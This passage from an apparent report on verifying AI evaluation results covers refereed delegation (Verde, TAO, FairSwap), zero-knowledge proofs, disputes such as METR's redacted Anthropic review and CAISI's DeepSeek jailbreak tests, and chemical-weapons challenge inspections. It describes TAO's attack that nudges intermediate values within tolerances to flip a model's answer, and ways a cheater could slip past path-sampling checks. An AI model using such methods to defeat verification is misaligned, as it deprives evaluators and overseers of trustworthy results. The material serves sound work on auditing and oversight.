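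Schnabl and colleagues publish the result openly, which wouldn't work for a confidential score. A bare hash wouldn't hide a whole-number score between 0 and 100 either, since anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and compare. Encrypting the result, or publishing a commitment that includes random data, would prevent this.

A run that someone stops early may leave no result. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave publishes one attestation when it starts and another with the result, so an unfinished run would be visible. However, the first attestation covers only the enclave's software and a fresh encryption key, so it doesn't identify the model or the questions. The enclave could fix this by publishing hashes of the model and the questions after both sides have uploaded their files and before the test begins. An adjudicator would then know which test had failed to finish, but not who had stopped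 it. The cloud provider's logs might show who did, but in the pilot the cloud provider was Google.

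## Verde and TAO: settling a dispute over a model's output by checking one step

Suppose the run does finish, but the two sides disagree about the result. In the earlier example, the reported score is 40 of 100 tasks solved, while the developer insists it is 25. An adjudicator could rerun the whole test, but it would need the weights, the questions and enough hardware to run a frontier model. A much less demanding method can find which of two computers made a mistake, and several recent systems apply it to machine learning.

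### Finding one step out of 1,024

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client with a weak computer that hires several powerful servers to do the same job. The client can always get the right answer if at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote needs more than half to be honest. A later journal article calls the method *Refereed delegation of computation*.

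Suppose the evaluator's and the developer's computers run the same 1,024-step program on the same data but report different answers. Each computer keeps a hash of its memory after every step. The referee first compares the hashes from step 512. If they match, the first difference is in the second half of the run; otherwise, it is in the first half. Each further comparison halves the range left to search. If the first difference arises at step 700, for example, the hashes match at 512, differ at 768, match at 640 and differ at 704. After ten comparisons, the referee knows that the hashes matched after step 699 and differed after step 700. It then runs step 700 itself to see which computer got it wrong.

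A program with a million steps needs only 20 rounds. Lying about the hashes doesn't help a cheater, because every stretch the referee keeps begins with a state that both sides accept and ends with one they dispute, so the cheater must have made a mistake somewhere in that stretch.

The method assumes that parties who run the model honestly always get identical results. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the parties can treat the source of randomness as one of the agreed inputs. They consider rounding differences between chips a harder problem.

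### FairSwap: a complaint in one message

The referee doesn't need to ask ten questions if the accused party has already committed to every step. *FairSwap* (Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, 2018) applies this idea to selling a digital file at a fixed price. The judge is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the buyer's money and has to settle the exchange only if the two sides disagree.

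Suppose the buyer knows the hash of the file it wants. The seller cuts the file into pieces, hashes them in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and its last hash is a commitment to the whole file. The seller encrypts the pieces and all the intermediate hashes, commits to the encrypted values, and sends them to the buyer. The buyer deposits the money, and the seller reveals the key.

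If the file is wrong but the seller has claimed the right final hash, at least one hash in the tree doesn't match the two values below it. The buyer sends the contract that hash and those two values, with a short proof that the seller committed to them. The contract recomputes that one hash and, if it doesn't match, returns the money.

A FairSwap buyer who complains has to prove a specific error by the seller, whereas a party complaining under the 1998 protocol doesn't have to give a reason. In return, the buyer can get its money back if the decrypted file is junk, a protection the 1998 protocol lacks. The agreed check can be something other than a hash. For a score report, it could test whether the task scores add up to the total. It could even run the model again, but the seller would then have to commit to every step of that computation. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) reduces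 the overhead of exchanges in which nobody complains.

A complaint reveals a small part of the file to the judge and, on a public blockchain, to everyone else. *Privacy-preserving FairSwap* (Avizheh, Haffey and Safavi-Naini, 2022) sets a stricter standard, under which only the buyer and the seller learn anything about the goods. A confidential score report would need something close to that.

### Verde: from a training run to one operator

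*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. Hashing the weights and training state of an 8-billion-weight Llama model takes about 15 seconds, so a computer can't do it after every small step. Verde therefore searches first for the training or inference step where two computers start to differ, then for the operator within that step, such as one matrix multiplication.

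Suppose two companies claim to have done the same training run of 8,000 steps but have different final weights. Each saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps, and sends their hashes to the referee, who finds the first checkpoint that differs. Both companies rerun the 400 steps leading up to it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the disputed 20 steps, saving a checkpoint after each one. In total, each company repeats 420 of the 8,000 steps, or 5.25 percent. Arun and colleagues put the general figure for 20 checkpoints per level at under 6 percent. With 100 checkpoints per level it falls to about 1 percent, but storing them takes a few terabytes for the 8-billion-weight model instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

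In the second phase, each side lists the operators of the disputed step in a fixed order and hashes a record for each one. The record contains the type of operator, its connections to others, and the hashes of all the numbers that go in and come out. The referee finds the first record that differs and asks both sides to open it. What it does next depends on the difference:

- If the operator or its connections differ, the referee looks them up in the agreed model graph, which is the plan of the network.
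- If an input differs, the referee asks where it came from. A weight needs a proof that it belongs to the agreed checkpoint, and only the honest side can produce one. An intermediate value has to match the output of an earlier operator, which both sides have already accepted.
- If only the output differs, the referee gets the inputs from the two sides and runs the operator.

The referee has to compute something only in the last case. Even the largest operator in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need dozens of megabytes of memory, while a checkpoint can take up many gigabytes.

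### When honest computers disagree

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two numbers first gives −99,999,999, which the computer rounds to −100,000,000, so the total is 0. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split them differently. Two honest parties could therefore end up in a Verde dispute, and the referee would declare one of them a cheat.

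Arun and colleagues deal with this by fixing the order of the additions. Their software library, RepOps, still computes different entries of a matrix in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. With RepOps, a 1-billion-weight Llama model took 58 percent longer to run and 67 percent longer to train on an Nvidia A100, and 218 and 374 percent longer on the older T4. The library also works only in 32-bit precision and on one graphics processor at a time, while developers typically use lower precision and many processors for their largest models.

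Verde also at least doubles the total computation, because two providers have to do every job. But Arun and colleagues estimate that a full cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

The guarantee fails if every provider gives a wrong answer. If five providers give five different wrong answers, the referee exposes four and accepts the fifth, and if all five give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle. A developer and a friendly evaluator could likewise agree on a flattering score. Honest parties can also make the same mistake, for example if they rent machines in the same data centre, so Arun and colleagues want providers that are unlikely to collude or share faults.

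### TAO: accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets each chip round in its own way and accepts a result if it is close enough.

1. The model's owner commits to the weights and the model graph, and publishes a tolerance for each operator.
2. The *proposer* runs the model and posts a commitment to the input and the output. If nobody objects within a set time, the *challenge window*, the result becomes final.
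3. A *challenger* that has rerun the model and found too large a difference can open a dispute. The proposer divides the graph into slices, and the challenger names the first slice with outputs outside the tolerances. They divide that slice again, and continue until one operator remains.
4. The challenger chooses between two final checks. One compares the proposer's output with a theoretical limit on rounding error. In the other, each member of a small committee reruns the operator, and the majority decides whether the output is within the published tolerance.

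The theoretical limit comes from the rules of computer arithmetic, so nobody has to trust a committee, but it allows much larger errors than chips actually make. Yao and colleagues measured the real differences by running each model on 50 inputs with four types of Nvidia processor. They set the tolerances for each operator at three times the largest differences they saw. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical errors.

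TAO tests these limits with an attack that has access to the weights, the input and all the tolerances. The attack makes many tiny changes to the model's intermediate values so that the model will choose a different next word, or a different label for an image or text, without exceeding any limit. It was run on an image classifier, the text model BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Against the measured tolerances, it never succeeded in 1,250 attempts per model, even when the tolerances were made three times looser. Against the theoretical limit, it succeeded on Qwen3-8B in up to 2.4 percent of attempts, depending on the probability the model originally gave the target word.

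That theoretical limit is statistical and should hold at least 99.9 percent of the time. With a limit that covers even the worst possible rounding, the attack succeeded in up to 12.6 percent of attempts on Qwen3-8B and 58.6 percent on BERT-large.

For a safety test, 2.4 percent could be a lot. The attack changes a single word, but an answer that begins with "Sure" may continue very differently from one that begins with "Sorry". A cheater can also look for prompts where the attack works. An adjudicator would therefore need a committee with an honest majority for the final check.

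The system raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. In normal operation, the software settings it requires added only 0.3 percent to the running time of Qwen3-8B. In a dispute, the challenger had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model.

These results cover fairly small models in 32-bit precision on Nvidia hardware. Yao and colleagues say new chips or software may fall outside the old tolerances and cause disputes between honest parties until someone measures new tolerances. The model's owner also has an interest in loose tolerances. Anyone with the model and the right chips can repeat the measurements, and an adjudicator should probably do so before the first test.

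Rounding can also change a word when nobody has cheated. If two words are almost equally likely, one chip may output the first and another the second, and the two answers then diverge completely. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for near-ties, such as taking the word that comes first in the alphabet. The rule also needs some tolerance, because rounding may make the words count as tied on one chip but not on another.

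### How long to leave a result open

A challenge window is a shared deadline, so it brings back the problem of choosing a length that suits both sides, which the 1998 protocol avoided. The window must also be long enough to rerun the test, because a challenger can't know that a result is wrong until it has its own result to compare.

The dispute adds more deadlines, since a party that doesn't respond in time loses the round. With two slices per round, TAO needed 11 to 13 rounds to narrow the dispute to a single operator. On BERT-large, dividing the graph into 12 or more slices reduced this to about three rounds, which would probably suit two institutions in distant time zones better.

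TAO also relies on deposits from proposers and challengers, and the loser of a dispute forfeits part of its deposit. Yao and colleagues calculate that the penalty must exceed what a cheater saves divided by the chance of being caught. If 5 percent of results are checked, a proposer that could save $1,000 by running a smaller model must risk losing more than about $20,000. This works for a cloud provider that wants to cut its computing bill. But a developer that needs a good score to release a product may gain millions of dollars from cheating, so the penalty would have to be far larger, or someone would have to check every result.

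### What the challenger and the judge have to see

The judge in these systems needs little computing power, but Verde's referee still has the model graph, the initial weights and the data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that shows the judge much less. The two sides commit to the value of every neuron and narrow the dispute to the first neuron on which they differ. They then reveal only the weights and values that feed into that neuron, and the judge checks the weights against an earlier commitment to the model. In Llama-2-7B, a neuron typically has 4,096 inputs, so the judge would see fewer than one in a million of the model's weights.

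| System | What the challenger needs | What the judge sees in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| FairSwap | The encrypted file and the key | One step of the agreed check and its inputs |
| Verde | The whole model, the data and the hardware to run it | The model graph, initial weights and data; sometimes the inputs of one operator |
| TAO | The whole model, the input and comparable hardware | Commitments and proofs; in a committee vote, one operator and its inputs |
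| Anchuri and colleagues | The whole model and the input | The input; the weights and values that feed one neuron |

The challenger is a bigger problem than the judge, because in all three systems that check a model, it has to run the model on the disputed input. After a double-blind test like the 2026 pilot, the evaluator doesn't have the weights and the developer doesn't have the prompts, so neither can run the model on that input or compute the intermediate values that the search compares. Allen and colleagues say this kind of dispute depends on everyone having the inputs. Yao and colleagues designed TAO for open models, or for settings where authorised verifiers can rerun a closed one.

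After a complaint, the evaluator could open its commitment to some of the prompts. It could no longer use those prompts in later tests, so it would want to open as few as possible. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how little a judge may need to check when two rivals disagree about which of two models is more accurate. Both rivals report the models' answers and the correct answers for the same sample of questions. If their reports differ, the judge looks up one disputed value itself and accepts everything else from the rival that reported that value correctly.

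In an evaluation, the two sides could compare their results task by task and open one prompt on which they differ. This shortcut depends on one side being entirely honest and accurate. If people graded the answers, as in the pilot, both sides have probably made some honest mistakes, and one wrong grade is weak evidence about the other 99.

Opening a prompt lets the developer rerun the model, but the evaluator still can't, so no one could contradict the developer if it presented a false computation. Someone independent would need both the weights and the prompt to check it, at least for that one dispute. An adjudicator's own laboratory could do the check under contract, without routine access to either secret. But a developer might still refuse to hand over its weights for every complaint.

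### Whether an enclave or a proof can replace the challenger

An enclave could do the rerun without revealing either secret. As in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs hashes of its inputs and outputs, which a regulator can check against commitments the owners published earlier. If both sides trust the hardware, this record shows which model produced which answer, so neither side needs to rerun the model.

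If they don't trust it, they could rerun the test in a second enclave that uses another maker's chips and a different host. If the two enclaves disagreed, a search like TAO's could find the first operator on which they differ, and the result would be right as long as one of the enclaves was sound. None of these papers builds such a system. Both sides would also have to load their files again, and a developer happy with the first result might not cooperate.

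A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that the committed model gave a certain answer, while keeping the weights secret from the evaluator and the judge. Anchuri and colleagues timed an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B and found that one proof took 388 seconds on a consumer graphics card. This is far too slow to do for every customer's question, but disputes are rare. If one proof per answer is enough, 500 answers would take a little over two days. A model 100 times larger might take more than seven months on the same card, although a large developer could divide the work among thousands of cards.

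The proof hides the weights from whoever checks it, but producing it requires both the weights and the prompt, so the developer could do it only after the evaluator had revealed the prompts. Allen and colleagues add that most such systems replace ordinary computer arithmetic with a simplified version, so the proven output can differ from the real model's output. The two sides would have to agree before the test on which version counts.

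Proving only the disputed step would be much faster, and would hide even the few weights that the judge otherwise sees. But someone has to find that step first, which again requires two parties that can run the model.

Anchuri and colleagues have another method that doesn't need a second run. The developer commits to the value of every neuron for a given answer, which takes about 6 milliseconds. The evaluator then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and checks each neuron on it against the committed weights. In experiments, the method distinguished Llama-2-7B's chat version from its base model, so it might detect whether a developer had swapped the tested model for another.

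The evaluator sees the weights along the path, roughly 1.7 megabytes for each answer, and checking 500 answers could reveal several percent of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving in zero knowledge that the values on the path are correct, without revealing them. They expect this to be faster than proving the whole computation but leave it to future work.

A random path can also miss a careful cheater. If all the false values are in one of a layer's 4,096 neurons, a single path has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. Checking more paths would help, but nobody has yet proved that the method catches every kind of forgery.

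## What recent disputes over outside evaluations of AI models were about

Checking a score step by step helps only if the two sides disagree about the score, and in the 2025 and 2026 disputes described here, they mostly disagreed about something else. These cases became public because someone wrote a critique, talked to a reporter or published a letter, so they don't show how common each kind of dispute is. Only one contained a question that an offline third party could have settled much as in the 1998 protocol, and only if the two sides had agreed to exchange the right documents.

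### A leaderboard score for a model that nobody could download

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited a score of 1,417 for Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. Meta mentioned in the announcement that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. It released the weights of a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

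LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the tested model to appeal to voters. LMArena tightened its policy and published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers, so that people could judge for themselves. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants.

This is very close to exchanging a score report for a statement about the model. LMArena could have offered its score in return for a signed statement that the tested weights, identified by their hash, were the ones Meta would release. Meta would then have had to either refuse, which would have been informative, or sign a false statement. Since Maverick's weights are online, anyone could have checked the hash. An offline third party would have been needed only if Meta had taken the score and then stopped responding. But LMArena's rules didn't require such a statement, so a third party would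 have had nothing to enforce in the actual dispute.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader complaint about LMArena, which let developers test unreleased versions in private and choose which one to publish. The count of Meta's 27 private versions, mentioned earlier, comes from this paper. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

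To show how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. If each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high. Votes cast after the release should gradually correct this if the developer releases the same model it tested, but they wouldn't undo what the developer learns about voters' tastes from 27 trials.

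LMArena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that every developer could use it, and that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. It disputed several of the paper's figures and called its simulations flawed. It also denied that developers who submit fewer versions are treated unfairly.

Both sides accepted that the private tests had taken place. They disagreed about whether the tests made the ranking misleading, which is a question of interpretation. Only LMArena, which had written the policy, could rule on it. An adjudicator applying that policy would probably have found no violation.

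A clearer rule could have turned part of the complaint into a delivery dispute. Singh and colleagues proposed that developers not be allowed to withdraw scores, and that LMArena set a public limit on the number of private versions. If developers also had to register a commitment to each version before testing it, a missing score would be visible, and a complainant could demand it without arguing about statistics.

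### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

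Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies worried evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that the description didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts were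 large. The two sources told Reuters that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

These accounts can be reconciled, because a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions alone and still remove the evidence for them. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. A promise about "key findings" leaves unclear how a company would treat a passage that falls into both categories.

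An offline third party could not have settled this dispute, because the two sides were still negotiating and neither had yet promised the other a particular document. They first needed to agree on which grounds justify a cut, how long the developer has to request one, and what the evaluator may tell readers about it. If the contract set a time limit, a developer that held a draft past the limit would be in an ordinary delivery dispute.

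The evaluator's independence is harder to put into a contract. Reuters notes concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions, including that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But according to Stan, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. An earlier article that Stan links to reports that Anthropic is paying the firm and acknowledged in the same announcement that this is not how it should work.

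Evaluators have also tried to set common terms through AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An adjudicator can check specific terms like these, such as whether a contract lets the developer veto a report. They are less help when an evaluator meets every formal condition but softens its conclusions in the hope of another contract.

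### Evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report

A report published three weeks after the Reuters story shows that an explicit agreement can give an outside evaluator access to a company's internal data, but not necessarily to everything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data, computing power used for training, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

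METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the terms on redaction. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide.

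Neither side accused the other of breaking the agreement. Anthropic got its redactions and METR got its disclosure, so the outcome was fair by the definition used for exchange protocols. Readers lost something, but they were not part of the contract, and a two-party protocol protects only the two parties.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic to object to the redactions and ask for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

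Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that the case against publishing the material did not apply to showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Commons committees have a formal power to call for papers but little means of enforcing it, especially against a company based abroad.

An offline third party could not have ruled for the committee either, because the clause covered any non-public information, which made every one of Anthropic's redactions valid. A narrower clause might have allowed only redactions that protect trade secrets of real use to a competitor, with a right to have someone else review disputed passages. That reviewer would need to see the passages but probably not the model's weights or anyone's test questions. Judging how useful a passage is to a competitor would still take expertise and couldn't be done just by checking a signature.

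A commitment would help with the smaller problem of verifying the complete report. METR could publish a hash of it alongside the redacted version. If the committee later received a confidential copy, it could use the hash to check that the text was what METR had written before the cuts.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows that an evaluator can itself report on redactions, though the arrangements have varied. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted text, and described the redactions made for the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that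 Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

### Whether 1.97 is less than two

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe evidence that both had seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version added, however, that it seemed plausible that the overall factor did exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would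 have been more informative than "less than two".

Brinsa is a commentator critical of the redactions, but METR's own conclusion is broadly similar. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

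Nobody disputed the arithmetic. Rerunning the calculation would give 1.97 again, which is both below 2 and roughly 2, so refereed delegation would reveal no error. Anthropic had written the threshold into its own policy and decided for itself whether its models had crossed it. METR could publish its disagreement but not overrule the company. In December, White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions about the acceleration, but that doesn't settle whether the August wording was misleading.

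METR and Anthropic had also disagreed about the quality of the argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. An adjudicator could confirm how many people answered the survey, but couldn't settle how many answers are enough to support a claim about catastrophic risk.

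A more precise threshold would have made part of this dispute checkable. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. If the threshold is 2, the choice of method alone can determine whether a company crosses it. The developer and the evaluator could agree beforehand on the benchmarks, the models, the period and how to treat uncertainty. They could, for instance, count the threshold as crossed once the estimated probability of exceeding 2 reaches 30 percent. An adjudicator with access to the data could then check the calculation.

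Companies seldom make claims in that form now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable systems would try to escape human control. Two parties could still agree on a test for that and have an adjudicator enforce their agreement, but nobody knows how the test would relate to the actual danger.

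### An American evaluation of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers without the company's cooperation. Neither side had promised the other anything. CAISI reported that one of the models, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around its safety training, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted.

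DeepSeek's account comes from a paper it published in *Nature* two weeks earlier, not from a reply to CAISI. The company rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate on its own, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when used with DeepSeek's risk control system. In February 2025, when several countries were restricting DeepSeek's products, the Chinese government objected that those countries were stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, called the CAISI evaluation politics presented as science and pointed out that it offered no evidence of backdoors or spyware.

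An outsider could check the computation more easily in this case than in the others. Anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and repeat the tests that use public questions. CAISI also used private questions, but if it committed to them beforehand, it could reveal a sample to a neutral laboratory. The laboratory would need no secrets from DeepSeek, but it would need CAISI's consent, which no international body has the authority to demand from an American government office.

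Even a perfect rerun would not resolve most of the disagreement, because 94 percent and "moderate" may describe different things. CAISI tested the bare model, while DeepSeek's better rating includes the safeguards of its own service. The leading proprietary American models are available only through services that may have their own safeguards. CAISI's figure is relevant to a company that downloads R1-0528 and runs it without extra protection, but less relevant to someone who uses DeepSeek's app. The parties could have agreed beforehand to test the bare model, the service with its safeguards, or both. Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI also depends on how much one trusts each government, which no exchange protocol can settle.

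Evaluators have much less freedom if the weights are secret. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. In the December letter, White nevertheless described continuing work with the UK's AI Security Institute on the safety and security of Anthropic's models. A third party would have had no exchange to complete unless Anthropic had already promised the institute its latest model.

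## Arms control inspections that begin with a complaint

Governments face a similar problem with weapons, since no state wants to open its military sites to a rival that suspects it of cheating. Some arms control treaties therefore require every member to agree in advance to admit international inspectors if another member complains. These procedures are the closest thing states have to a third party that acts only on request.

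The most far-reaching inspection of this kind is the *challenge inspection* under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is responsible for both challenge and routine inspections. As Bertha (2021) explains in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, members declare their chemical weapons and certain chemical plants, and inspectors check those declarations. Routine inspections normally don't cover undeclared plants, so a member that suspects another of hiding one can ask for a challenge inspection.

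### Who can ask, and who can stop it

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any place under another member's control (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). According to Bertha, the accuser doesn't have to show that the suspected violation affected it. The OPCW's own staff can't start an inquiry, even if they suspect a violation. In October 2025, its Director-General reminded members that only they can act on credible allegations of chemical weapons use (OPCW, 2025).

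Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex lists what a request for a challenge inspection must contain. The accusing state must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer it would like to send. It must also say which treaty provisions it thinks the other state has broken and how, and provide the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location at first, but the accused state must receive it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

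The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps the accuser correct any gaps. The Executive Council, which represents the members, then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty and vote against the inspection. Members who abstain or are absent therefore in effect help the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

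When the council reviews the inspectors' report, it also considers whether the accuser misused the procedure and, if so, whether to make the accuser pay some of the cost.

### The timetable

Most of the deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Time | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The accused state has received the request and the exact location |
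| 12 hours after arrival | The accused state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | It has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after arrival | It has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | It has given them access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors have finished, unless the accused state agrees to an extension |

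The 108-hour deadline leaves up to three days to negotiate the perimeter. Any alternative perimeter must contain the whole area the accuser requested, and it becomes final if the two sides can't agree. For plants the state has already declared, the inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours.

While they wait, the inspectors may film the exits, keep traffic logs, and take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may also inspect departing vehicles, within limits, but not people or their private cars.

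These rules suit chemical plants, which are hard to dismantle and remove unnoticed in four and a half days, but they would work badly for AI models. A developer could delete or replace a model's weights within hours, and an employee could carry out a copy in a pocket. Inspecting a model would require something like a commitment made before the dispute, so that inspectors could detect a later substitution.

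### Managed access

The accused state has to let the inspectors in, but it can negotiate what they see. Suppose the inspectors suspect that a missile factory also fills shells with nerve agent. Under *managed access*, the factory may put papers away, cover the guidance systems and log off its computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether samples contain substances on the treaty's lists, so that the results don't reveal the missile fuel's formula. It may let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

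In return, the state must allow as much access as it can and may not use these protections to conceal a violation. If it covers a machine or closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it is hiding is unrelated to the complaint, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. The inspectors must report how much access they got and how far it let them do their job.

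Britain has practised challenge inspections at its own government sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises the lessons, including that no building is too sensitive for some form of access and that hosts shouldn't be too helpful. When they were, inspectors in the trials became suspicious and felt they were being led.

Under the treaty, the accused state can also identify passages in the draft report that are confidential and unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to withhold them from circulation. METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, let the company remove any non-public information.

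Managed access depends on separating the secret from the evidence. Inspectors looking for nerve agent lose little if a missile's guidance system is covered, because it holds no evidence of the agent. In AI evaluation the secret and the evidence can overlap, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out. If the dispute is about whether a training method hid a model's abilities, inspectors need to see the method itself.

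### Why nobody has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No one had used a related procedure for investigating alleged chemical weapons use either. OPCW documents from the first half of 2026 mention milder complaints but no challenge inspection.

Deterrence can't be the whole explanation. The treaty's designers hoped that the threat of challenge inspections would deter violations, and it may have deterred some, though nobody can count the weapons programmes that were never started. But Bertha notes that investigators have established the use of chemical weapons several times since 1997, most notably in Syria. In May 2026, an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions there, including aerial bombs and rockets, as AFP reported in *Undeclared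 chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

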